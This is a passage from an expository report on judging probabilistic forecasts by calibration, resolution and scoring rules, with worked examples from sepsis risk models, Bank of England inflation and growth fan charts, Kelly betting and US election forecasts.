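All these guarantees are averages over patients, and Hullman mainly objects that doctors have to answer for individual decisions. If Alice dies after a doctor decided to wait, the doctor and the hospital may have to show that nobody could have made a better decision with the information they had. A well-calibrated record doesn't show this, because many models can be equally well calibrated and still give her different risks of sepsis.

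In the invented record, one model could give all 200 patients in the second group a 16% risk, while another could give the surgical patients 28% and the rest 4%. Both are perfectly calibrated. If Alice hasn't had surgery, the first model puts her above the 11% threshold and the second puts her below it. The second has better resolution, which is a good reason to prefer it, but a third model might use her blood pressure and put her above the threshold again. Multicalibration would rule out the first model once surgery was on the list of groups, but the list could always omit a relevant characteristic that nobody had thought of.

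Hullman also points out that some methods achieve calibration by adding noise. Such a method might randomly assign a 5% risk to Alice and 30% to an identical patient. Both forecasts could be part of a calibrated record, but a doctor could hardly defend treating the two patients differently because of a random draw.

Judging forecasts by decisions doesn't answer this objection. No swap regret means that waiting was the best policy for the patients whose doctors waited, taken together, but it doesn't show whether waiting was right for Alice. The doctor's defence would have to rely on groups too, because the only evidence that waiting is reasonable at a 4% risk comes from other patients. But the doctor can explain why those patients are relevant and what information about Alice was available at the time, and a calibration score includes neither.

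A reader who replied to Hullman argued that the only way to show that a model improves decisions is to assign its use at random and compare the results. The reader described a randomised trial of a sepsis warning system in an emergency department, published by Tarabichi and colleagues in 2021. The system cut the median time to antibiotics from 3 hours to 2.3 and reduced deaths very slightly. A trial like this can detect problems that no test of the forecasts would find, such as warnings that come too late or that doctors ignore, but it too measures an average benefit.

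## Inflation, budgets and future bank balances

A hospital can check its sepsis forecasts against thousands of patients. A central bank that publishes four forecasts a year needs 25 years to collect a hundred, and by then the economy will have changed. A household has even less data, because it can observe only one history of its own savings. Economists also tend to forecast quantities, such as next year's inflation rate, so they need a way to check calibration for quantities as well as events.

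### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England began publishing probability forecasts of inflation in 1993 and of economic growth in 1997. It draws them as fan charts, in which coloured bands spread out from the latest figures to show how likely different future values are. According to *Calibrating GDP Fan Charts Using Probit Models* (Turner and Chalaux, 2019), the Bank starts from the spread of its past forecast errors. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, then decides whether to widen the fan or tilt it up or down. The forecast for each quarter is a bell curve whose two halves may have different widths.

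To test such a forecast, we wait for the outcome and look up the probability that the forecast gave to a value that low or lower, which statisticians call the probability integral transform. Suppose the curve for some quarter is symmetrical, centred on 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If inflation turns out to be 2.5%, this probability is 0.80. If the forecaster is calibrated, about 10% of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of their forecasts, 10% in the next tenth, and so on, so over many forecasts the probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many land in the middle, the fans are too wide, and if they pile up near 1, the forecasts are too low.

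In *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts*, Galbraith and van Norden (2009) examined every forecast up to the second quarter of 2008, from 62 quarterly reports for inflation and 44 for growth. The inflation values were spread more evenly than the growth values. At almost every lead time, too few of the growth values were near zero, so growth fell near or below the lower edge of the fans less often than the forecasts implied.

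A forecaster who knows nothing about the current state of the economy can pass this test by publishing the same fan every quarter, provided its overall spread is right. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, constructs a series in which each value largely determines the next, but by a rule too complicated for the usual tests to detect. Someone who always publishes the same bell curve passes, although anyone who knew the rule could publish a far narrower one. Tsyplakov therefore prefers to compare forecasters by their average scores.

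Galbraith and van Norden tested for resolution by turning each fan chart into a yes-or-no forecast. They calculated the probability that inflation would not exceed the Bank's target, and the probability that growth would be below 2.5%. The table shows their results for the forecasts that assumed unchanged interest rates. It reports calibration error as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the estimated true probability, and resolution as a share of its highest possible value.

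| Quarters ahead | Inflation: calibration error | Inflation: resolution | Growth: calibration error | Growth: resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.066 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.22 | 0.151 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.02 |

Two years ahead, the inflation forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated but barely distinguished one quarter from another. The growth forecasts were worse. The highest possible resolution is at most 0.25, so their 0.19 share of it is less than 0.05, smaller than the calibration error of 0.066. By these estimates, always stating the overall frequency of weak growth would have earned a better Brier score than the Bank's at all three lead times, though nobody knew that frequency in advance. The growth record is short, and only some of its deviations from calibration were statistically significant.

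### One recession or four bad quarters

Those records end just before the worst of the financial crisis. In August 2009 the Bank acknowledged that its forecasts from early 2008 had given no significant probability to the inflation and growth that followed. It also widened its fan charts for growth and tilted them downwards.

The damage a crisis does to a forecaster's record depends on whether we count it as one miss or several. Suppose a bank has made 48 quarterly forecasts of annual growth, and four outcomes in a row fell in the lowest 1% of the fan. If the 48 outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have a record at least that bad about once in 730 attempts. But annual growth figures overlap, so a collapse in one quarter also lowers the annual figure for the next three. It may be fairer to treat the record as 12 separate years with one disaster. A calibrated forecaster would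 see at least one such disaster in 12 years about 11% of the time. Galbraith and van Norden similarly considered late 2008 to be essentially one observation, which was too little to show how likely such a downturn had been.

Turner and Chalaux think that the Bank's committee often foresaw the right dangers but was "too timid" in tilting its fan charts, and they suggest that the fans already looked embarrassingly wide. Other forecasters did no better at foreseeing recessions. From 1991, fewer than 10% of the OECD's spring forecasts for its mostly rich member countries correctly identified a recession in the following year. In its October forecasts over 27 years, the International Monetary Fund predicted that an average of five economies would shrink the next year, but an average of 26 did.

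Turner and Chalaux propose estimating the probability of a severe downturn from financial markets, unemployment and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. When the probability is high, they tilt the fan by an amount based on forecasters' errors in earlier downturns. For forecasts made just before the financial crisis, their fans clearly beat the Bank's. They acknowledge that the method can't predict a downturn with an unusual cause, such as a trade war, and a pandemic caused the next downturn.

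### Inflation after the pandemic

British inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight points above the Bank's forecasts from the middle of 2021. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) measures how much worse its forecasts became. One year ahead, the typical error in its inflation forecasts was 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 and 3.7 points in 2022–25. (These are root mean squared errors, which give large misses extra weight.)

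The report covers the Bank's central forecasts, not the probabilities in its fans, but we can estimate how such a change would affect a fan. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, a band of about one point either side of the forecast will contain 90% of outcomes. If the standard deviation rises to 3.7 points, the same band will contain about 21%. A forecaster who had set the fan's width from five years of past errors would have been calibrated until the errors grew.

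The Bank also could not have learned the right correction from its earlier mistakes. Galbraith and van Norden describe studies by Wallis and Clements from 2003 and 2004, which found that the year-ahead fan charts gave too much probability to high inflation. A forecaster who kept lowering that probability in response would have been even less prepared for 2022.

Other forecasters also struggled, and the Bank compares itself with them to separate its own failings from the turbulence of the period. Over 2015–25, a simple model that predicts inflation from its own past had a typical error 1.2 times the Bank's one year ahead, but did as well as the Bank two and three years ahead. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also concludes that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite their large recent errors. These comparisons don't show that the Bank's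 forecasts were calibrated, since all the forecasters may have been far too confident.

In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) tested the probabilities in the Bank's fan charts at all lead times together, over the period from 2004 to the start of 2025. Surprisingly, the inflation fans passed all three versions of the test, while the growth fans failed two. The inflation fans probably passed because the surge, though enormous, was a single episode, and the tests allow for correlation between errors in neighbouring quarters. With so few separate episodes, a pass means only that the evidence was too weak to reject calibration.

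A forecaster also has to decide how much weight to give an episode like this. If the errors of 2022 count in full, the fan charts may be far too wide for years. In *Censored density forecasts* (2023), Mitchell and Weale record that an extreme error happened but ignore its exact size. The resulting forecasts were more stable, and after the financial crisis and the pandemic they outperformed the Bank's official ones.

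Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended that it drop the fan charts. Climate Econometrics' *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data* reproduces his reasons, which were that the charts had "weak conceptual foundations", conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and received little public attention. He did not cite poor calibration as a reason. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all his recommendations. In *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, its governor, Bailey (2025), announced that the Bank's reports would now describe detailed scenarios alongside the central forecast. Scenarios may help the committee and the public think about what could go wrong, but evaluators can't check the calibration of a scenario that has no probability attached.

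### Forecasts with conditions attached

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces Britain's official budget forecasts, has to state whether the government has a better than even chance of meeting its targets for borrowing and debt. It therefore aims for forecasts that are equally likely to be too high or too low, as the OBR's *Do you take a deliberately cautious view in your forecasts* explains. The OBR also publishes fan charts, with bands that each contain 20% of the probability, and bases them on the size and distribution of past official errors. Such a chart will fit the old record almost automatically, but it will fit future outcomes only if the errors stay much the same, the assumption that failed for inflation.

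The even-odds claim is easy to test but hard to refute. Out of 20 independent annual forecasts, a forecaster who meets the standard will have between 6 and 14 outcomes above the forecast about 96% of the time. A biased forecaster with a 65% chance each year of an outcome above the forecast will fall outside that range only about a quarter of the time. Debt forecasts are harder still to judge, because debt accumulates. If a government borrows 1% of national income a year more than forecast for five years, its debt ends up about 5% of national income higher than forecast, so successive debt errors are not independent.

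The OBR's forecasts also assume that current policy continues. If the government raises taxes after seeing a bad forecast, the outcome will differ from the forecast without showing that the forecast was wrong. The Bank's central forecasts have the same problem because they assume that interest rates and energy prices will follow the path that financial markets expect. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor, a member of the Bank's committee, calls them "what-if" exercises that will justifiably miss if the assumptions fail. The Bank estimates that unexpected rises in energy prices account for about half of the peak error in inflation. It got this estimate by rerunning its own models with the true energy prices, so the estimate depends on how accurate those models are. Even then, the Bank couldn't fully explain why inflation stayed high, and after 2022 its medium-term forecasts were repeatedly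 too low.

The Bank's chief economist, Huw Pill, argues in the foreword to the 2026 report that people should judge the committee by whether it meets its inflation target, and that forecasts are only a means to that end. This decision-based standard suits an institution whose forecasts can change what happens. If the committee foresees high inflation and prevents it, its good decision makes the forecast look wrong. But unlike forecast errors, the inflation that a different policy would have produced cannot be observed. A committee that missed its target by nine points may have made good decisions in terrible circumstances, and another may have hit its target by luck.

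### A balance that grows on average and usually shrinks

Critics who say that money has no long-run frequency often have in mind a balance that multiplies instead of adding. Imagine savings of £100 that grow by 50% when a fair coin lands heads and shrink by 40% when it lands tails. The average result of one round is a gain, because

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05.

After 100 rounds, the mean balance is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times the starting balance. But one head and one tail together multiply the balance by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical balance shrinks by about 5% a round. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the balance is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the starting balance.

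| Heads in 100 rounds | Final balance | Chance of at least this many heads |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | less than 1p | 98% |
| 50 | 52p | 54% |
| 56 | £126 | 14% |
| 60 | £4,915 | 2.8% |
| 70 | about £47 million | 1 in 25,000 |

A player needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, and 86% of players get fewer. About half of the mean comes from runs with 72 or more heads, which happen in roughly one run in 160,000. A survey of ten thousand players would probably include no such runs, so its average would be far below the true mean.

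Peters and colleagues distinguish the frequency of an event across many possible futures from its frequency over time. The two agree for the coin, since half of all players get heads in any round and a single player gets heads in about half of all rounds. They differ for the balance, whose mean across players rises by 5% a round while almost every player eventually loses nearly everything. The balance therefore never settles around a typical positive value, even though the coin has a long-run frequency.

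Defenders of calibration can reply that the forecaster should forecast the growth rate rather than the level. On a logarithmic scale, gains and losses add up, and their average settles at −0.053 a round, a fall of about 5%. After 100 rounds, nine players in ten will have average growth of roughly −12% to +2% a round. After 10,000 rounds, the range narrows to between −5.8% and −4.4%. A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance before each toss will therefore be calibrated about the coin and, in the long run, right about the growth rate.

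Höltgen's result about predicting how well a plan will turn out also applies here if each round's utility is the logarithm of its growth. When the forecasts add up to the actual number of heads, they also give the exact final balance. But small errors matter much more than they did for umbrellas. Swapping one tail for a head multiplies the final balance by 2.5, so an error of five heads in 100, which is ordinary luck, changes it by a factor of about 98. About nine in ten players end up within a range whose top is more than two million times its bottom. A forecaster can therefore be nearly calibrated about the tosses and still be very wrong about the final balance.

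Economists already follow the defenders' advice to use growth rates instead of levels. The Bank forecasts inflation, the growth rate of prices, rather than the price level, which has risen for generations. Yet the Bank's errors grew about sixfold within a few years. Using growth rates removes one source of instability, but the growth rate can also change. If the coin started landing heads 60% of the time, the typical balance would grow by 4% a round instead of shrinking by 5%, and nobody could be sure for some time that the coin had changed.

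A forecaster can at least look for signs that a trend has changed. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, blame some of the Bank's failures on unpredictable shocks and some on its slow reactions. They show that a forecaster can estimate a new trend from a run of large and growing errors in the same direction. But four errors in the same direction will happen by chance one time in eight, so a forecaster who reacts to every short run will often correct a trend that hasn't changed. The method also can't prevent the first errors in a run, because it needs them to detect the change.

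### How much to stake

The player with the coin is losing money because the stake is too large. Suppose they stake only a share f of their money each round and keep the rest safe. Heads multiplies the total by 1 + 0.5f, and tails multiplies it by 1 − 0.4f. The average logarithm of the growth is

½ log(1 + 0.5f) + ½ log(1 − 0.4f).

The Kelly stake is the f that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

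0.5 / (1 + 0.5f) = 0.4 / (1 − 0.4f),

so 0.5 − 0.2f = 0.4 + 0.2f, and f = 0.25. With a quarter of the money at stake, heads multiplies the total by 1.125 and tails by 0.9. The typical growth is √(1.125 × 0.9) − 1, or about 0.6% a round.

| Share staked | Typical growth per round | Median after 100 rounds | Mean after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.47% | 1.59 times the start | 1.86 times |
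| 25% | 0.62% | 1.86 times | 3.46 times |
| 50% | 0 | unchanged | 11.8 times |
| 100% | −5.1% | 0.005 times | 131 times |

The coin and its probability are the same in every row. Someone who cares only about the mean should stake everything, and someone who wants the best typical result in the long run should stake a quarter. Both choices require a calibrated forecast of the coin, but the forecast doesn't determine which one is better.

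Kelly betting also links the growth of the player's money to the log score. A bookmaker who offered this bet and expected to break even would have to believe that the chance of heads was 4/9, because 4/9 × 50% equals 5/9 × 40%. The player believes that it is 1/2. Dividing the player's probability for each outcome by the bookmaker's gives 1.125 for heads and 0.9 for tails, which are the factors by which Kelly betting multiplies the money. The logarithm of this factor is therefore the player's log score minus the bookmaker's, as in Judd's betting game. MacKay (2025) derives the same link in *Who has the best probabilities?* for a simpler bet that either doubles the stake or loses it. The best share to stake on that bet is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of winning.

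Overconfidence leads to overbetting under the Kelly rule. If the player believes that heads has a 60% chance when the true chance is 50%, they will stake 70% of their money. Heads then multiplies their money by 1.35 and tails by 0.72, for a typical loss of about 1.4% a round on a bet that would be profitable with the correct probability. MacKay notes that many gamblers guard against such errors by staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. If the mistaken player staked half, or 35%, their money would still typically grow by about 0.5% a round. A player with the correct probability who stakes half the Kelly amount gives up only a quarter of the growth.

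### Weather roulette

Forecasters can use this link to score each other in money. In 2009 Hagedorn and Smith proposed a game called weather roulette, in which the house sets odds using one forecast and a player bets using another. If the house gives an outcome a probability of q, it pays £1/q for every £1 bet on that outcome if it happens. Each day the player divides all their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities in their forecast, as Judd's bettor did. If they gave probability p to the outcome that happened, their money is multiplied by p/q. Hagedorn and Smith express the result as a daily rate of interest, which people without training in statistics can understand.

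We can play the game with the invented record of 100 forecasts from the beginning of the report, in which the forecaster used probabilities from 10% to 90% and a perfectly calibrated rival always said 42%. If the rival runs the house and the forecaster bets, the forecaster's £1 grows by an average of about 17% per forecast, reaching about £7.9 million after all 100. The rival loses despite being perfectly calibrated, because the forecaster knows which days are likelier to be wet.

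These sums are hypothetical, since no real house would keep offering the same odds to a customer who was winning so much. The interest rate also applies to only one kind of user, who can bet any amount on any outcome and reinvests everything. The roofer, who can only cover the roof or leave it open, may prefer a forecaster with a lower rate. The log score's infinite penalty for giving 0% to an event that happens corresponds to bankruptcy here, which MacKay considers realistic for a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome.

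### Probabilities and payoffs

Taleb doubts that scores for yes-or-no forecasts can ever represent real financial exposure. The trader who expected the market to rise but bet on a fall had to consider the size of the fall as well as its probability. Taleb gives a similar example from options, contracts that pay more the further a price moves past some level. An option may be worth buying even if it has less than one chance in a thousand of paying anything, because the payment could be huge. A yes-or-no bet on a "collapse", by contrast, pays the same amount however severe the collapse is. Taleb compares it to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness.

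His mathematical argument concerns fat tails, which means that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose a forecaster correctly states the probability that a loss X will exceed some large amount K. A careless user might estimate the expected cost of such losses as K times that probability. Under a bell curve this is nearly right when K is large, because losses that exceed K usually exceed it only slightly. Under a fat-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding K falls in proportion to 1/K^α, with α greater than 1, the true figure is larger by a factor of

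α / (α − 1).

The factor is 1.5 if α is 3. If α is 1.15, a value Taleb uses in one illustration, the factor is 7.7 and doesn't shrink as K rises. Two forecasters could each give a calibrated 1% chance of a loss above £1 million, even though the average loss beyond that point was £1.1 million in one case and £7.7 million in the other.

One reply is that nobody has to stop at a single threshold. The expected amount by which a loss exceeds K is

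∫ P(X > s) ds, taken over every s above K,

so a complete set of correct yes-or-no probabilities determines the expected payoff. A fan chart supplies such a set, and the continuous ranked probability score checks all the thresholds at once. Taleb anticipates this. He observes that matching an open-ended payoff with yes-or-no bets would take infinitely many of them, which would turn a prediction market into an ordinary financial one.

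The thresholds that matter most may be too high to check against any record. With α at 1.15, about half of the integral comes from losses more than 100 times K. Only one in 200 losses above K is that large. If losses above K happen in 1% of years, an evaluator would wait about 20,000 years on average to see one that large.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, propose a way to check forecasts of both the probability and the size of extreme outcomes. For occurrence, they divide the share of outcomes above a high threshold t by the average forecast probability of exceeding t. This ratio should be close to 1. For severity, they take only the outcomes above t and find where each one falls within the part of its forecast distribution above t. These values should be evenly spread, like those for the whole fan. A forecaster is tail calibrated if both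 conditions hold more and more closely as t rises.

A forecaster might correctly give a 1% chance of a loss above £1 million but expect such losses to average only £1.1 million when they really average £7.7 million. That forecaster would pass the occurrence check but fail the severity check. Taleb is therefore right that calibration at one threshold can conceal a disastrous error, but the error is also a failure of calibration once the forecast covers amounts. Judging forecasts by money instead may not reveal the error any sooner. Allen and colleagues cite a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from every forecast with the wrong kind of tail, and they show that using several rules together doesn't help. The log score and weather roulette share this weakness.

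Checking tail calibration still requires extreme outcomes. In a record of 62 inflation forecasts, we should expect fewer than one outcome in the top 1% of the fan. Allen and colleagues tested their method on European rainfall, where long records from many places provide the extremes that economists lack.

Expected payoffs can mislead people too. The player who stakes everything on the coin has an expected balance of about £13,000 after 100 rounds, but only a 14% chance of finishing ahead. For someone deciding what to do with their only savings, the chance of finishing ahead is more useful than the expected balance.

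### Judging forecasters by the crises that happened

In *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, Tichy (2023) explains why judging forecasters by whether they predicted the last crisis rewards the wrong people. Someone who predicts a financial crisis every year attracts little notice while the economy is doing well, then gets television interviews and book sales when a crisis arrives. A forecaster who knows that others will check only the crisis years has a reason to exaggerate. Lerch and colleagues named this problem the forecaster's dilemma in 2017.

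Suppose crises happen in 2 years out of 20. An honest forecaster gives a 10% chance every year, and a doomsayer gives 90%.

| Years checked | Honest forecaster's Brier score | Doomsayer's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The 2 crisis years | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| All 20 years | 0.09 | 0.73 |

The mistake comes from choosing which years to score after seeing what happened, so using a proper score doesn't prevent it. A calibration check over all 20 years exposes the doomsayer, whose probabilities add up to 18 expected crises when only 2 occurred. Tail calibration's occurrence check also exposes the doomsayer, because it includes the probabilities from quiet years.

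Milder versions of the mistake are easy to miss. Tichy imagines a supermarket that checks its sales forecasts by grouping products according to how many they sold. The forecasts for products that sold nothing will look too high, because no forecaster predicts negative sales. The forecasts for the best sellers will usually look too low, even if every forecast was calibrated. The supermarket should instead group products by their predicted sales and compare each group's average sales with the prediction.

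The same caution applies to the verdict on the Bank's fans in 2008. Turner and Chalaux's bolder fans did better than the Bank's in forecasts made just before the worst recession in decades, but comparing only those forecasts favours any method that leans towards predicting a downturn. A fair comparison would also include the quiet years, when a fan that tilts downwards assigns too much probability to a recession.

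## A presidential election

Americans have elected a president 20 times since the Second World War, and candidates, party loyalties and polling methods have changed so much that few of those elections resemble the next one. The forecasts people argue about today cover only the last five elections, starting in 2008, when Nate Silver founded the website FiveThirtyEight. A central bank collects five inflation forecasts in little more than a year.

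### From polls to a probability

According to *Polling averages and political forecasts* (2024), a forecast has to connect the polls today, the polls on the eve of the election, and the result. Someone who reads today's polling average as a forecast assumes that all three will be the same. But opinion can move during a campaign, and even the last polls can be wrong.

Suppose a candidate leads by 2 points in the state that will decide the election, and the difference between polls at this stage and the final margin has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the candidate has a 69% chance of winning. A second forecaster who sees the same lead but allows for errors twice as large will say 60%. *What's gonna happen between now and November 5* (2024) identifies the allowances for changes in opinion and polling errors as a key difference between forecasts. Past campaigns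 don't show how large these allowances should be. In the last 70 days, the polls moved by about 3 points in 1988 and about 9 points in 1976.

FiftyPlusOne, a polling and forecasting company, describes in detail how its 2026 model forecasts elections to Congress. The model gives older polls less weight, corrects for each polling firm's usual lean, and shifts polls sponsored by campaigns or partisan groups about 2 points towards the other side. It combines the polls with experts' ratings and with "fundamentals" such as incumbency and past results, giving the most weight to whichever has had the smallest errors in earlier elections. It then simulates the election many thousands of times, allowing for errors that similar seats share. A candidate's probability of winning is the fraction of simulations that the candidate wins. Presidential models also add up the electoral votes in each simulation.

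The table shows the last forecasts that FiveThirtyEight published in 2016 and 2020, and the one that Silver published independently in 2024.

| Election | Forecast | Winner | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 71% for Clinton | Trump | 0.504 |
| 2020 | 89% for Biden | Biden | 0.012 |
| 2024 | 50% for Harris | Trump | 0.250 |

The average is 0.255, so someone who had said 50% every time would have done slightly better. Other forecasters were much more confident in 2016, and some gave Clinton a 98% or 99% chance of winning. In 2024 some people accused forecasters who called the race even of giving up. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) replies that bookmakers also offer even odds when two teams look equally good.

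### What forecasters offer as evidence

Three elections are too few for a calibration plot, so forecasters look for more cases. FiveThirtyEight (2023) published calibration plots of its forecasts and measured their skill against historical averages. FiftyPlusOne ran its new model on the congressional elections from 2012 to 2024, using only the data available at the time. The favourite lost in 83 of 2,129 forecasts. Among races where the favourite had at least a 65% chance, the favourite lost in eight House races and no Senate races.

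These figures measure accuracy more than calibration. A forecaster who had given every favourite a 100% chance would have picked the same winners. To check calibration, we also need to know how many losses the probabilities implied, since too few losses would count against the model as much as too many. The company's designer, G. Elliott Morris, also built the model knowing how those elections had turned out, whereas no one forecasting the next election will know its result.

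Safe states also help the score. Morris himself has pointed out that a monkey throwing darts doesn't know that Wyoming will vote Republican and Connecticut Democratic. People already know this, so a model can gain resolution from these states without providing new information, as the forecasters for Hamill and Juras's two islands did. Morris suggests a tougher comparison, with a pundit who expects each state to vote roughly as it did last time.

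### How many elections it takes

Suppose a candidate's true chance is 70% in every election, and that one forecaster says 70% and another says 60%. If the candidate wins, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the first forecaster gains 0.07 on the second. If the candidate loses, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the first forecaster falls back by 0.13. The expected gain is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01,

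and its standard deviation is 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. Over N independent elections, the standard error of the average gain is 0.092/√N. For the expected gain to equal two standard errors, N must be about 340, which would take more than 1,300 years. After 25 elections, or a century, the worse forecaster would still be ahead about 32% of the time.

In general, if the truth is p and the second forecaster is wrong by d, the number of elections is

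N = 16p(1 − p)/d².

| True chance, and first forecast | Second forecast | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99% | 40 | 160 |
| 70% | 50% | 84 | 336 |
| 70% | 60% | 336 | 1,344 |
| 70% | 65% | 1,344 | 5,376 |

Switching to the log score doesn't help with the 70% and 60% forecasters, who would need about 350 elections.

MacKay explains that luck dominates these comparisons because the average penalty for a 10-point error is tiny compared with the effect of luck on a single result. If the true chance is always 50%, a forecaster who always says 60% has a 16% chance of beating one who correctly says 50% over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay once won his mathematics department's tournament for predicting the 64 matches of a football World Cup, but he concluded that he had probably been lucky, because his margin was 0.002 and a convincing one would have been about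 0.02.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) apply this kind of reasoning to elections in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. They first compare a pundit who tosses a coin with a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time, as FiveThirtyEight did from 2008 to 2020. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of picking more winners than the pundit. A forecaster with 85% accuracy would need 12 elections, and one with 55% accuracy would need 559. They then suppose that a candidate's true chance of winning is always 89%, FiveThirtyEight's last figure for Biden. A forecaster who says 89% would need 2,588 years to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than one who says 85%.

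These are optimistic figures, since they assume that forecasters' skill never changes and that elections are independent.

### Fifty states on one night

A presidential election also produces results in 50 states and the District of Columbia, but these provide less evidence for judging forecasts than 51 independent events would. If the polls miss the same kind of voter everywhere, the forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction.

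Suppose a Democrat leads the polls by 2 points in each of ten states. A shared polling error, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, moves all ten states together, and each state also has a separate error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The combined standard deviation is about 4 points, so the correct forecast gives the Democrat a 69% chance in each state.

| Shared error | Chance of winning each state | Expected wins out of ten |
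|---|---|---|
| Polls overstate the Democrat by 3.5 points | 23% | 2.3 |
| None | 84% | 8.4 |
| Polls understate the Democrat by 3.5 points | 99.7% | 10 |

The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the calibration plot from a single night will usually look bad. With the shared error, the Democrat wins between six and eight of the ten states on about 19% of election nights, compared with about 70% if the errors were independent. The standard error of the observed share is about 35 percentage points, but error bars that treat the states as independent would put it at 15.

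Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for the variance of an average over N states whose results all have the same correlation ρ with each other. It implies that the N states are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the example, ρ is about 0.53, so ten states are worth 1.7 independent trials and fifty would be worth 1.9. Adding counties or precincts wouldn't help, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ. To get more evidence, we need more election nights.

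In 2024 Trump won all seven states that both campaigns treated as close. If each had been an independent coin toss, one side or the other would have swept them only one time in 64. A forecaster who gave each state 50% but allowed for errors shared across states would have thought a sweep quite likely.

State results still provide some evidence. Grimmer and colleagues assumed FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was correct and used it to simulate thousands of years of elections, keeping its correlations between states. They then counted how many elections it would take to distinguish that model from others.

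| Rival forecast | Elections, judging by electoral votes | Elections, judging by state probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The Cycle | 653 | 17 |
| The Economist | more than 1,000 | 21 |
| PredictIt, a betting market | 44 | 22 |
| FiveThirtyEight's own 2016 forecast | 39 | 14 |

The first column uses the average absolute error in the number of electoral votes, and the second uses the Brier score. State probabilities shorten the wait to between 56 and 88 years. But a forecaster can be better on average across the states and worse at predicting the president, because a few large, close states usually decide the election.

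### Using the margin of victory

In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman, who helped to build The Economist's model, argues that these calculations exaggerate the problem because they mostly reduce an election to who won. Forecasters also predict the margin, and a sensible forecast of the margin would not have treated the 1984 landslide as a coin toss. Grimmer and colleagues replied that even a forecaster who had been right 85% of the time since 1980 would not be distinguishable from the coin-tossing pundit until 2028. Gelman answered that this comparison still counted only winners.

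Of the two forecasters who saw the same 2-point lead, one expected errors with a standard deviation of 4 points and gave the leader a 69% chance of winning, while the other expected 8 points and gave the leader 60%. If the first is right, it takes about 400 elections to tell them apart by the winners alone, but about 11 using the log score on the margins, because results that keep landing close to the forecast soon show that the second forecaster's range is too wide.

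The margin helps much less when forecasters disagree about the size of the lead. Suppose both expect errors of 4 points, but one predicts a lead of 2 points and the other a lead of 1. Their forecasts are again 69% and 60%, and telling them apart by the margins takes about 256 elections. Gelman similarly concludes that forecasts easily beat coin tosses and that results can discredit a bad model, but that nobody will ever have enough data to choose between reasonable ones.

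The record of margins so far doesn't even show whether polls or fundamentals produce better forecasts. Grimmer and colleagues found that from 2008 to 2020, forecasts based mainly on polls missed the two-party vote share by an average of 0.9 points. The average of the forecasts based on fundamentals, which political scientists publish weeks or months earlier, missed by 1.0 points.

### Judging by losses

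A critic of calibration might prefer to ask which forecaster saved people more money. Suppose a firm will lose L if the candidate wins, and can insure itself for tL. The 70% and 60% forecasters give it different advice only if its threshold t is between 60% and 70%. If the candidate wins, the firm that insured is better off by (1 − t)L, and if the candidate loses, it is worse off by tL. With a true chance of 70%, the expected advantage of insuring is (0.7 − t)L, and the expected advantage equals two standard errors after

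0.84 / (0.7 − t)²

elections. With a threshold of 65%, the answer is 336, exactly as for the Brier score. With a threshold of 61% it is 104, and with 69% it is 8,400. A firm with a threshold of 50% would never learn which forecaster was better, though it would have no reason to care.

Forecasts can also cause harm that scores don't measure. One forecaster who had given Clinton a 98% chance of winning in 2016 wrote afterwards for the University of Virginia's Center for Politics that marketing such probabilities to the public is at best a disservice. Overly certain forecasts may persuade some people not to vote, which could matter in a close race. A calibrated forecast of 98% could do this as easily as a badly calibrated one. But nobody can observe how the election would have gone without the forecasts, so this effect is even harder to measure than accuracy.

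### Testing by betting

Another way to test a forecaster is to have a sceptic bet against them. Glenn Shafer, one of the developers of defensive forecasting, called this "testing by betting" in 2021. The sceptic starts with £1, can't borrow, and places each bet before the result is known, at the odds implied by the forecast. If the forecasts are right, the chance that the sceptic's money ever grows to £20 is at most one in 20. A sceptic who reaches £20 therefore has good evidence against the forecaster, and the evidence gets stronger as the money grows.

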